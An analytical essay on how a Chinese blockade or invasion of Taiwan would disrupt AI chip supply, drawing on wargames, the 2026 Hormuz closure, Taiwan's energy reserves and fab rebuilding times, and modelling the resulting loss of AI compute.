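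*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports 24 runs of a wargame about a Chinese landing on Taiwan in 2026. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three or four weeks, according to Vermilion China's newsletter issue *#26*. The rules drew on past battles and on estimates of how often each weapon destroys its target. The scenarios included a base case, pessimistic and optimistic versions, and one in which Taiwan fought alone.

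In most of the war-game scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the Chinese landing, and Taiwan kept its autonomy. Cancian and Heginbotham write that the winners paid heavily. The fighting cost the American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces tens of thousands of people, along with hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and it wrecked Taiwan's economy. The Debrief's *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan becomes less likely after recent war games*, a second-hand account, reports that under the most likely conditions China lost about 90 per cent of its landing craft on average, and more than 30,000 of its troops were taken prisoner. Wang, reporting for the South China Morning Post, highlighted a warning that there is no "Ukraine model" for Taiwan. If Washington chose to defend the island, its own forces would have to join the fighting quickly.

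The 2025 series consisted of 26 games about a blockade in 2028. In each game, China has already decided to act, Taiwan resists, and nobody uses nuclear weapons. Each side had four levels of force. China's, from lowest to highest, were coast guard boardings, the use of submarines and mines, open attacks at sea, and a wider war. Taiwan could keep its forces near home or attack the blockaders, and the United States could join the fighting at sea or also strike the Chinese mainland.

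In 21 of the games, staff held both sides at fixed levels for twenty simulated weeks, to see who would have a motive to escalate. These are some of the results, all from the versions without special preparation by Taiwan:

| China uses | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coast guard and militia boardings | Taiwan, keeping its forces near home | 13 per cent of merchant ships get through |
| Coast guard and militia boardings | Taiwan's navy and air force | Taiwan destroys hundreds of Chinese vessels; conditions are normal by week 14 |
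| Submarines and mines | Taiwan's navy and air force | Electricity falls to a third of demand by week 10 |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan and US forces at sea | Electricity meets demand from week 7 |
| Open attacks at sea | Taiwan and US forces at sea | 11 per cent of merchant sailings end in destruction; the economy recovers by week 13 |
| All conventional forces, including strikes on land | Taiwan and US forces, at sea only | China bombs the power grid and electricity falls to zero in week 5; the United States loses two aircraft carriers |
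| All conventional forces | All US conventional forces | About 20,500 dead on the US side and 13,500 on China's |

The death tolls leave out people killed on land, so the real cost of the larger wars would be higher.

Taiwan could defeat a coast guard operation alone if it was willing to shoot first, but it could not defeat the Chinese navy. American weapons without American forces made little difference. In a war game where Washington supplied munitions and intelligence, as it has for Ukraine, Taiwan and its suppliers sank 13 Chinese submarines instead of three, but hardly any more cargo arrived. Once China used military force, the United States had to fight or accept that Taiwan would give in.

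In the war game of open attacks at sea, Taiwan stayed supplied, but both sides would have gained from extending the fighting to targets on land. Chinese forces put 25 American warships out of action while their missile launchers on the mainland were safe from attack. China lost 684 fighter aircraft, mostly to American planes flying from bases in Japan that it could not attack.

Natural gas on the island ran out first, after about ten days. The team also calculated that if no cargo arrived at all, electricity would drop to 73 per cent of its normal level in the third week. It would fall to 24 per cent in the ninth, when the coal would be gone and nearly all manufacturing, including chips, would stop. Food would last about nine months. A blockade could therefore threaten the chip supply even if no missile hit a factory.

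### What players did when they could choose

In the other five games of 2025, about 50 outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, chose their own level of force. Most were reluctant to escalate. When the other side seemed to escalate, they tended to respond with a small escalation meant as a signal, which the other side often misunderstood.

Two of the five games grew into a general conventional war, with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam. In a third, China and Taiwan fought each other while the United States refused to escort convoys and instead seized Chinese shipping at distant straits. In the fourth, China offered during talks to end the blockade if Taiwan's president stepped down and American forces left, but time ran out before a settlement. The fifth ended in an agreement that Chinese and Japanese ships would jointly escort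 merchant vessels to Taiwan. It had the fewest deaths of the five, about 500.

The short blockade may therefore be hard to keep short. A plan for getting through six months without new chips would also need to account for the blockade turning into a war within weeks. But two wars in five games do not imply a 40 per cent chance of war, because five games are too few, none of the players came from China, and the organisers told them to make the most effective moves they could, not to predict what the governments would do. The choice of players also mattered, since the Taiwan team refused to discuss concessions when it was made up of Taiwanese citizens.

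It is also unclear whether the United States would join. In the CSIS discussion, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities argued that it should stay out. She thought American interests were even smaller in a blockade than in an invasion, because ships could still reach Japan and South Korea, and she expected public attention to fade quickly. Eaglen replied that the greater harm would come later, if China learned that it could change borders and rules without consequence.

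### Signs for and against an early move

The war games don't measure how likely a crisis is, because each starts after China has decided to act. To judge the likelihood, analysts look at what Chinese leaders say and what Chinese forces do.

Much of the worry about 2027 comes from Admiral Philip Davidson, then the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, who told Congress in 2021 that the threat of an invasion could become real within six years. Former CIA director William Burns later said that Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027 but had not necessarily decided to do so. US intelligence agencies judged in 2026 that China had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. At least one warning with a date attached has already proved wrong. General Mike Minihan, who led the US Air Force's transport command, wrote in a memo leaked in January 2023 that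 his gut told him the United States would fight China in 2025.

An assessment about invasion does not rule out less severe actions. Even if China has no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, it could still order a quarantine that year.

The purge of China's generals makes an early invasion less likely, in my reading of it only for a while.

 

On 28 August 2026 Beijing removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Only Xi and one other of its seven members remain. The Institute for the Study of War sees the purge as a drive against corruption that also puts loyalty ahead of combat experience. A landing on Taiwan would be among the most complex military operations ever tried, and new commanders would need time to prepare for it. In the longer term, though, Xi may have fewer people willing to tell him that an attack would fail, now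 that he has removed his senior generals, including Zhang, who had been close to him.

China has special barges for landing troops, but Cancian notes that it is not buying cheap amphibious craft in the numbers that would signal an imminent invasion.

China's military drills point towards a blockade more than a landing. Chinese state media said that in December 2025 the PLA rehearsed blockading Taiwan's ports to cut off its power. Cancian reports that an exercise in April 2025 simulated strikes on Taiwan's ports and energy sites, particularly its gas terminals.

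Daily Chinese activity around Taiwan has also changed, according to the Institute for the Study of War's late-August update. Chinese military aircraft made 125 incursions into Taiwan's air defence zone in August 2026, less than half as many as in August 2024 or August 2025. Taiwan's coast guard counted a record 244 Chinese government and civilian vessels in nearby waters in July, up from 58 a year earlier. China began permanent patrols east of Taiwan in May. The institute thinks Beijing has adjusted its strategy of coercion, and the fall in flights does not mean it has eased off.

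Ships like these would run a quarantine, which relies much less on the skills that the purge may have damaged. An invasion in the next year or so therefore looks unlikely, and a quarantine looks considerably easier to start.

### What the odds mean for a plan's length

Forecasts of a Taiwan crisis are hard to compare because they answer different questions. An exchange of fire at sea might count as a "conflict" but not as an "invasion", and a quarantine might count as neither. In an Atlantic Council survey that Cancian cites, 65 per cent of experts expected a conflict over Taiwan within ten years. That figure is the share of experts who said yes, not the probability of a conflict. If every expert on a panel put the chance at 55 per cent, all of them might say they expected a conflict.

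Swift doubted that giving a blockade a precise likelihood was useful, because so much depends on world events at the time. A planner still needs some estimate, if only to see how much a plan's duration matters.

If the chance of a serious crisis is 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for five years is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, which leaves a 23 per cent chance of at least one crisis. Over ten years, that chance rises to 40 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other annual rates. Its last column covers 2027 to 2039, roughly the period of delay in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which postpones superintelligence until 2040.

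| Chance per year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 4% | 10% | 18% | 23% |
| 5 per cent | 10% | 23% | 40% | 49% |
| 10 per cent | 19% | 41% | 65% | 75% |

Slower plans are more exposed to a Taiwan crisis. If the chance of a crisis is 5 per cent a year, a plan that depends on thirteen years of calm has only about an even chance of getting them. Faster plans are not necessarily better overall, because hurrying has its own dangers, but anyone who proposes a long delay should expect a crisis along the way and say what happens then.

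The yearly risk may not stay constant. Davidson worried about a period when China's forces had grown stronger but new American weapons had not yet arrived, which would put more of the risk in the early years. A plan or the AI race might also change the yearly risk. If a long agreement improved relations enough to cut it from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, thirteen years under the agreement would carry about the same total risk as five years without it.

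### A forecast that includes a war

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance that transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at or below the cost of a person, would arrive by 2043. They listed ten conditions, including one about war, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had been met, and multiplied the results.

Five of the conditions were technical or industrial, such as inventing the algorithms and producing enough chips and electricity. The other five were avoiding derailment by regulation, delays that AI itself causes, war, pandemics and economic depression. The paper put the chance of avoiding derailment by war at 70 per cent, with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as its main example. Multiplying the probabilities of all ten conditions gave 0.4 per cent.

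War contributed little to that very low figure, which would have been about 0.6 per cent without the war term. Spread evenly over twenty years, a 30 per cent chance of derailment is about 1.8 per cent a year, well below the 5 per cent in the example above.

A reader objected that losing Taiwan's factories would not make AGI infeasible, because Samsung seemed to be only about one generation behind TSMC and had recently made Nvidia's leading processors. The two forecasters agreed but expected a delay of a few years, because Nvidia would have to compete for Samsung's capacity, adapt its designs to different factories and wait for new ones to be built. Investors would also be wondering whether the war would spread.

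A more general objection is that splitting an event into ten conditions tends to produce a low probability, because a forecaster who is slightly too pessimistic at each step ends up far too pessimistic overall. The conditions also overlap. A war over Taiwan could easily cause a depression, so a forecaster who estimates the two separately may count the same disaster twice.

The delay also matters only if AGI would otherwise have arrived near the 2043 deadline. If AGI were due in 2030, it would still arrive well before 2043 even if a war in 2028 delayed it by five years. The forecasters accepted that their estimate depended on this, because they thought AGI, if it came at all, would most likely come in the last years of the period. Anyone who expects AGI sooner can't simply use their 70 per cent, and needs to estimate how likely a war is before their own date and how long it would delay AGI.

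## How a blockade or war would cut the supply of AI chips

How long a Taiwan crisis would delay AI depends on how quickly it disrupts the chip factories and what state it leaves them in. A war could stop production in a day. A blockade would take longer, as ships stopped coming, power stations ran short of fuel, and the factories slowed down with their last chips stuck on the island. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 showed how quickly shipping can stop, and it tested Taiwan's fuel supply.

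### Ships stop calling

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, normally carries oil equal to about a fifth of world demand. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Iran retaliated, drones and projectiles hit several merchant ships, and within a day at least 150 vessels had anchored around the strait, according to MarineLink's *Commercial Vessel Risk Rises Sharply, Insurers Cancel War Risk Cover* (2026).

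On 1 March, several P&I clubs, the mutual insurers that shipowners run for themselves, gave 72 hours' notice that they would cancel some war cover in the Gulf. The clubs together insure about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and buy insurance of their own from reinsurers. *Gulf War Risk Insurance Pulled as Reinsurers Exit* (Schuler, 2026) explains that so many clubs acted at once because their reinsurers had pulled out, and they had to cancel cover or carry the risk alone. No government had formally closed the Strait of Hormuz, but traffic fell from about 138 ships a day to as few as 28.

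Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks Beijing could copy Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz. His essay *How Hormuz Could Shape China's Taiwan Strategy* (2026, reposted by QOSHE) argues that Iran shut the strait without a navy, because a handful of strikes persuaded insurers that the passage was too risky. China could create similar doubt around Taiwan with drills, inspections and restricted zones. Freymann told Fox News (2026) that China already harasses ships and aircraft in ways that could gradually drive away insurers, shipping lines and airlines.

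But the insurers probably mattered less at Hormuz than Freymann suggests. Their cancellations took effect on 5 March, after most of the traffic had gone, and they kept selling cover for single voyages, as Schuler (2026) reported in *Insurers Say War Cover Still Available for Gulf Voyages*. Sheila Cameron, head of the Lloyd's Market Association, said that about 1,000 vessels were still in the area and that most stayed at anchor mainly because owners and captains feared for their ships and crews. Schuler's list of damaged ships and dead workers also contradicts the claim, repeated in the Australian Naval Institute's *Markets close strait before missiles fire*, that the market emptied the Gulf before anyone fired a missile.

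China might therefore have to hit some ships, or convince owners that it would, to clear the seas around Taiwan as quickly. The Taiwan Strait is about 180 kilometres wide, according to Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), so passing ships have more room to keep their distance. But ships bound for Taiwan must dock at one of a few large ports. Most shipping lines also want to keep calling at Chinese ports, which gives Beijing a peaceful means of pressure that Iran lacked. This may be why shipping experts told the CSIS team that commercial lines would obey Chinese instructions.

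Insurers' fear of a war would also hurt China's own trade. RUSI's *Gulf War III is a Warning* suggests that insurers unsure whether America and Japan would join a war might extend their danger zone well into the Pacific. The Washington Times (2026) reports an argument that China would face an "insurance blockade", since it underwrites less than 15 per cent of global cargo shipping. This gives Beijing more reason to avoid a war than a quarantine, which it could tighten or relax as insurers reacted.

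Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz was slow to recover, but Gulf oil exports nearly returned to their pre-war level. In late November, about 32 ships a day were crossing with American naval help, and 17 tankers had been struck since the start of the month, according to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026). PortNews' *Swedish marine insurer urges ships to stay out of Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the insurer Swedish Club was still telling owners to stay away unless a voyage was essential. UA.News' *Hormuz freight and insurance remain 10 times higher* cites data from the firm Kpler showing Gulf oil exports of 16.7 million barrels a day since the beginning of October, compared with 17 million before the war. Exporters used convoys and routes that avoided the strait, and paid about ten times the pre-war price for freight and insurance.

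Taiwan could expect less of a recovery, because its sea trade has to pass through its own ports and American escorts would face the Chinese navy instead of Iran's. Buyers of AI chips would pay almost any freight rate, since a chip weighs little and sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Taiwan would find it much harder to bring in fuel, which is bulky and has to keep arriving.

### Fuel runs short

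Taiwan imported 95 per cent of its energy in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Iran war tests Taiwan's energy resilience*. Natural gas produced nearly 48 per cent of its electricity, up from about 17 per cent in 2006, because governments had cut back coal and closed the last nuclear plant. The gas arrives by tanker in liquefied form, and the island stores only enough for 11 days. It has about 150 days of oil, but oil now plays a small part in power generation. *封鎖啟示錄*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, gives the same figures for gas and oil stocks as of February 2026. It attributes the small gas reserve to a lack of capacity at the import terminals, where plans to expand have met protests.

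Before the war, about a third of Taiwan's LNG came from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz. If the strait stayed closed for long, the economy ministry planned for the state oil company CPC to first redirect cargoes from countries such as the United States and Australia, then arrange swaps with Japan and South Korea, and finally buy whatever else it needed on the open market (Liu and Lee, 2026, *Gas supply secure through March, minister says amid rationing fears*). On 9 March the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Taiwan had already secured 20 of the 22 shipments it needed for March and April (Tseng and Ko, 2026, *Taiwan's natural gas supply sufficient through April, minister says*).

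By October, fighting had closed the Bab el-Mandeb strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, and the bombing of a pipeline had kept Saudi Arabia from delivering two months of contracted oil. CPC, Taiwan's state oil company, still said that it had secured the island's oil and gas through the end of the year, according to Infobae's *Taiwán afirma que su suministro de gas y petróleo está "asegurado"* (2026). The government asked for an extra budget of about $12.9 billion to hold down energy prices. It also expects the United States to supply more than 20 per cent of Taiwan's LNG imports in 2026, double the share in 2025, according to UA.News's *US share of Taiwan's LNG imports to exceed 20% in 2026* (2026).

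Taiwan's officials therefore have some reason for confidence. According to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026), the economy ministry in July rejected a warning from Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, that an interruption of Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. But the ministry's record comes from a crisis thousands of kilometres away. Every stage of its plan depends on tankers docking in Taiwan, which a blockade would prevent wherever the gas came from.

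Gas deliveries would take time to resume after a blockade ended. In June, when Washington and Tehran seemed close to a deal on reopening Hormuz, Taiwan's CPC did not expect the first Qatari cargoes until early September (Liu 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*).

### Power for the fabs

TSMC alone uses almost 10 per cent of Taiwan's electricity, and makers of electronics and electrical equipment together use nearly a quarter, according to the Atlantic Council.

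These shares, compared with the CSIS estimates for a total cut-off (73 per cent of normal electricity in the third week, 24 per cent in the ninth), suggest how long the government could protect the fabs. In the third week it could keep TSMC at full power by cutting everyone else's supply by about 30 per cent, which would be painful but possible. In the ninth week TSMC would need about two-fifths of the remaining electricity, at the expense of hospitals, water pumps and homes, and the whole electronics sector would need all of it. Taiwan's leaders might favour the fabs for a while, because chips are one of their best arguments for foreign help, but TSMC's suppliers of gases and chemicals also need power.

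A summer blockade would probably bring rationing sooner, because electricity demand in July has been up to 40 per cent higher than in February.

Fabs are vulnerable to interruptions. A wafer, the silicon disc on which a fab prints its chips, goes through hundreds of steps over roughly three months, and a sudden power cut can ruin the wafers inside the machines. With warning, engineers could shut down in an orderly way and protect the equipment, but they would probably still lose some unfinished wafers.

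### Helium

Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers while machines print and etch them, and they have no good substitute for it. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, so the Hormuz closure raised fears that chip factories would run out.

Estimates of chipmakers' helium stocks varied widely. A helium consultant quoted in Tom's Hardware's *the global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking* thought that chipmakers can store about six weeks' worth, while the director of a Taiwanese think tank estimated that TSMC had "several months" of supply. Firstpost reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months' worth. Sources also disagree about how much of Taiwan's helium comes from Qatar. Firstpost puts the share at about 30 per cent, but the ratings agency Fitch, cited in IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*, says Taiwan depends on Qatar for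 most of it.

*Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, June 2026) warned that East Asian fabs had almost used up their safety stocks of 60 to 90 days and would soon have to reserve helium for their most profitable chips. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* found no sign of a shortage at Samsung or SK Hynix ten weeks into the war. TSMC's revenue then rose 51 per cent in the third quarter, so any shortage had not stopped its AI business. It might still have reduced output of less profitable chips, which would fit Kara's forecast.

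Recycling is probably a large part of the explanation. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 per cent of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights, so it needs to buy only the remaining 10 to 20 per cent. A stock that would last six weeks without recycling could therefore last 30 weeks or more. In a blockade, Taiwan would almost certainly run out of electricity before TSMC ran out of helium.

### Chips stop leaving

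Finished chips usually travel by air. If a quarantine affected only ships, TSMC could keep exporting until it ran short of power or materials. If flights stopped too, as they do in the short blockade test case, exports would end that day, regardless of how much natural gas Taiwan had stored.

Customers abroad would then have only the chips that had already left Taiwan. Since air freight takes days, the chips in transit would cover only a few days of demand. Stocks are probably thin, and chips have no strategic reserve as oil does. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying in early 2026 that the company could not keep up with demand, and customers who are short of AI chips tend to install them as soon as they arrive. During the last general chip shortage, the US Commerce Department found that the typical buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days of supply in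 2019 to less than five in 2021. Its survey covered ordinary chips, not AI chips, but it shows how far stocks can fall in a shortage. A reasonable guess for AI chips is a few weeks of supply, with some more in half-built servers outside Taiwan.

Several weeks' or months' worth of unfinished chips would remain inside Taiwan's factories. In the early weeks of a blockade, TSMC could keep making and storing processors, but it could finish AI chips only while its stock of Korean memory lasted. The stored processors would still be there when the blockade ended, so customers would get those chips late. Once the fabs lost power, TSMC would permanently lose each further week's production.

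### What the 90 per cent figure covers

Taiwan produces roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, Fox News reports, as many others do, without saying when or by what definition. A likely origin is a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. It put 92 per cent of the world's capacity for making chips below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8 per cent in South Korea, using data for 2019. (Nanometre figures are now labels for generations of technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.)

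This popular figure is an imperfect measure of Taiwan's role in making AI chips today. It predates TSMC's factory in Arizona, includes processors for phones and laptops, and leaves out memory, where Taiwan's share is much smaller. Taiwan's share of leading AI chips depends on TSMC, which still had nearly all of its most advanced capacity on the island in early 2026.

Taiwan's share of packaging is probably even higher, at least for chips that TSMC makes. According to Stratechery, wafers from Arizona were still going to Taiwan for packaging and testing in early 2026.

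The claim that Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of AI servers usually refers to Taiwanese companies, such as Foxconn, which also have factories in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. A blockade would stop only the assembly on the island, and the other factories could keep working for as long as they had chips.

### What would be left

**TSMC in Arizona.** TSMC's first fab in Arizona has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024. These are good enough for AI but no longer the newest generation. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips in its second fab there and 2-nanometre chips in later ones. In 2020 it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month at the site, and in 2022 it said the first two fabs would together make more than 600,000 a year when complete, or about 50,000 a month. TSMC's total capacity, including older kinds of chip, is around 17 million wafers a year, so the two fabs at full output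 would make up less than 4 per cent of it.

The main weakness of chip production in Arizona is packaging. TSMC plans to build packaging plants there, and Amkor, an American packaging company, has aimed to start production nearby in 2028. If a blockade came before either was ready, the Arizona fabs would keep producing wafers that nobody could turn into finished AI chips in large numbers.

TSMC's American plans have grown quickly, reaching $265 billion in commitments by October 2026, according to *Тайвань рассматривает ужесточение ограничений на продажу чипов для искусственного интеллекта в Китай* on the Russian technology site iXBT. TSMC was also discussing a giant factory called Terafab with Elon Musk, but they had not agreed on who would run it. It has also agreed to add four Arizona plants by 2028, in addition to the three already planned, according to Jacobs's *Washington tells Silicon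 Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*.

American fabs will probably still make only a small part of the world's AI chips in 2028, because plants that companies have committed to build by then may not yet be producing. Wei told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build, that TSMC's spending in 2026 would add almost no capacity that year and only a little in 2027, and that capacity would grow significantly in 2028 and 2029. Jacobs expects that by 2030 the projects now under way will raise US capacity for chips of all kinds by about half, which would still leave the country with only about 10 per cent of global output. The US share of the most advanced chips could be higher, since TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's goal is to move about 40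 per cent of Taiwan's chipmaking to the United States.

**Samsung and Intel.** Samsung has advanced fabs in South Korea and is spending about $45 billion on two more in Taylor, Texas, where Tesla is the first major customer. Intel makes advanced chips in Arizona and does some advanced packaging in New Mexico, so it can finish a processor without sending it to Taiwan. The US government has agreed to take a 10 per cent stake in Intel, partly to preserve an American alternative to TSMC.

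Neither Samsung nor Intel could quickly take over Nvidia's orders. Each factory's process has its own design rules, so engineers have to redo much of a chip's design before another company can make it. Stratechery estimates that getting a chip to work on a new process takes years. Companies that had already prepared a version of their chip for Samsung or Intel would be much better off, but few have wanted to pay for that because TSMC has been the safer choice in normal times.

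TSMC's first fab in Japan, in Kumamoto, makes older types of chips, mainly for cars and cameras. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy government support, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips from 2027, but it has never made chips in volume.

**Korean memory.** A Taiwan crisis would also affect memory made in South Korea. That memory has to reach TSMC's packaging lines, and SK Hynix relies on TSMC for the base die, the bottom layer of its newest generation of memory stacks. Micron, the American alternative, makes a large part of its memory in Taiwan.

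South Korea, like Taiwan, depends on imports by sea. It got 64.7 per cent of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and its LNG arrives by tanker. After the Hormuz closure, the government secured about four months' supply of chip-grade helium, according to TrendForce, and the two companies signed new long-term contracts with suppliers that draw mainly on American helium. Those contracts would help in another Gulf crisis, but if insurers treated the waters around Korea as part of a war zone, American helium would be nearly as hard to deliver as Qatari helium.

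The rest of the world could therefore still make some advanced processors and a lot of memory during a blockade, but it would struggle to package them together into finished AI chips. Packaging would probably be the tightest limit for the next year or two.

### Restarting after a blockade

If a blockade ended within six months and left the fabs intact, TSMC would still have its machines and engineers. It would first ship the chips stored on the island, then the processors it had made but could not package without Korean memory.

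New production would take longer. The power stations would need fuel, and the Hormuz case suggests that shipowners would be slow to return while they doubted the peace. Engineers would have to clean and recalibrate the idle machines. A wafer started on the first day would take about three months in the fab, plus time for packaging and testing. If the fabs had lost power early in a six-month blockade, customers might go nine or ten months without a normal flow of new chips. A blockade of three or four weeks might disrupt supply for little longer than the blockade itself, because the government could probably keep the most important fabs running throughout.

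The first few weeks of a blockade would mostly delay chips, but the months after that would destroy production. Allowing for a six-month gap in supply may therefore not be enough to plan for a six-month blockade.

### Rebuilding after a war

In a war, missiles or nearby fighting might knock out the fabs, or their own staff might disable them. Even if China captured them undamaged, it would struggle to run them, because TSMC depends on foreign suppliers for spare parts and maintenance, and engineers from ASML work alongside its own staff. Those suppliers would have little reason to help an occupier, and governments would probably forbid it. Chip supply would then depend on how soon other countries could replace the island's production.

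Published answers range from less than two years to more than a decade, but they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About 20 months | Putting up one fab in Taiwan, with experienced builders and suppliers nearby |
| Two to three years | Wei's figure for building a new fab |
| At least three years, and $350 billion | The 2021 study's estimate for replacing all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking elsewhere |
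| A decade or more | Replacing the capacity along with the suppliers, skilled staff and know-how |

The shortest estimate for building a fab would hardly apply in a war, because it assumes that Taiwan's builders and suppliers are available. Companies that build fabs estimate that projects take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there more than four years later, in late 2024, even though it was peacetime and TSMC's own engineers flew in from Taiwan to help.

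After a war, many governments would want new fabs at the same time. ASML sells only a few dozen extreme ultraviolet machines a year, and fabs in Arizona, Korea, Texas and Japan would compete for them. The world economy would probably be in a deep slump, making it harder to finance the fabs, although governments might pay whatever it took.

Pessimists worry more about losing know-how than losing buildings. A fab's value depends on its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, and TSMC's engineers have learned to reach high yields on processes where others have failed. If those engineers were killed or trapped on an occupied island, companies elsewhere would have to learn much of this again. Taiwan also makes specialised materials that foreign fabs use, so Samsung's and Intel's existing factories might slow down too. One pessimistic estimate is that world chip production would fall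 to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years.

That seems too pessimistic for AI chips. It treats all chips alike, but AI companies could outbid almost all other buyers for the remaining capacity. Samsung, Intel and TSMC would also already have working fabs outside Taiwan, and some Taiwanese engineers would already be abroad or would escape. Three years still looks too short, given how long TSMC's Arizona fab took under favorable conditions. A partial recovery of AI chip production within three to five years, and a full recovery in closer to ten, fits the evidence better than either end of the range.

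These numbers will change as the American plants open. If war broke out in 2027, there would be almost no advanced packaging for TSMC's chips outside Taiwan. By 2032, Arizona might have several complete production lines, which would leave the world with much more supply during a war, although the share lost would still be large.

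## What a chip cut-off would do to AI progress and to the US–China balance

A cut-off would leave installed compute running, but AI companies would lose the growth in compute they have come to count on. The size of the loss would depend on how fast compute had been growing, how much of that growth came from Taiwan, and how long the gap in supply lasted.

### A model of installed compute

Call the compute in place at the start of a year S, and suppose it normally grows by a factor g over the year. New chips then add (g − 1) × S. If a share s of the new chips comes from Taiwan and none of those arrive, the year ends with

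S + (1 − s) × (g − 1) × S

Suppose, in round numbers, that the industry's stock of AI compute, S, triples in a normal year (g = 3) and that Taiwan makes 90 per cent of new chips (s = 0.9). A normal year adds 2S and ends with 3S. Without Taiwan, new chips add only 0.2S and the year ends with 1.2S. The industry then has 40 per cent of the compute it expected, even though its existing chips all still work.

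Epoch AI publishes the data for more realistic values, counted in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak speed as a multiple of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running, assuming buyers need three months to install a chip.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. When sales grow steadily for long enough, the cumulative total grows at the same rate. Applying that rate to the 20 million gives about 50 million by the end of 2026, with 30 million sold during the year. This fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million in 2026.

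Taiwan now makes more than 90 per cent of the new chips. Huawei will produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 3 per cent of the 30 million, and TSMC makes nearly all the rest. The table uses s = 0.95 to allow for what Samsung and Intel might add. With g = 2.5, a year without Taiwan ends with 1.075S.

In the table, the cut-off starts on 1 January 2027. The blockade lasts six months but interrupts the chip supply for nine, because the fabs need time to restart. In the war scenario, the rest of the world makes a steady 3.75 million H100-equivalents a year.

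| End of | No crisis | Short blockade, chip factories expand on schedule | Short blockade, expansion slips nine months | War over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2027 | 125 | 78 | 65 | 54 |
| 2028 | 313 | 266 | 160 | 58 |

*Compute sold to date, in millions of H100-equivalents, before any chips wear out.*

The damage from a short blockade depends mostly on whether TSMC's new production lines are still finished on schedule. If they were, their output would soon far exceed the lost chips, and by the end of 2028 the world would be only about two months behind where it would otherwise have been. If output instead resumed at its pre-blockade level, the world would still be almost nine months behind. The longer delay is more likely, because a blockade would also hold up deliveries of chipmaking machines.

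A war would leave the world with less than a fifth of the compute expected by the end of 2028, assuming the 2.5-fold growth would otherwise have continued. TSMC expected little new capacity from its 2026 spending before 2028, so growth might have slowed anyway, in which case the loss would be smaller.

Running compute would grow by about a quarter after the cut-off, from 40 million to 50 million H100-equivalents, before levelling off. If installation takes three months, about 10 million H100-equivalents sold in late 2026 would still need power and cabling when exports stopped.

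Peak speed also misses some of the gains from new chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw compute, because newer hardware has better memory and faster links between chips. Companies that serve users would therefore lose more from a cut-off than the table shows.

### Chips wear out

A typical AI chip probably lasts three to six years, according to Epoch AI. Losing old chips hardly matters in a normal year, because they are a tiny part of a fast-growing total, but it would matter a great deal a few years into a war that cut off the supply of new ones.

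If every chip lasts exactly four years, only about 8 million of the 50 million chips in place at the end of 2026 would be gone by the end of 2028, and the few new chips would roughly replace them. By the end of 2029 the total would be about 41 million. With 2.5-fold annual growth, 60 per cent of the chips in place at the end of 2026 are less than a year old. All of these would fail during 2030, leaving the world with about 15 million chips.

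Chips fail at different times, and their lives are short partly because owners replace working chips with newer ones that do more for the same electricity. In a shortage, owners would run chips until they broke and take parts from dead servers. In a world at war, compute would probably stay roughly flat for several years, then decline at a rate that depended on how soon new fabs opened.

### Moving chips from users to research

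AI companies use their chips both to develop models and to run them for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. If it stopped serving customers, it could roughly double the compute it uses to develop models right away.

But OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in each of the last two years, so a doubling equals only six months of its usual growth. The doubling can also happen only once, and it would take chips from the customers who pay for much of the research. Moving half of the customer chips to research would raise research compute by 50 per cent, or three to four months of growth.

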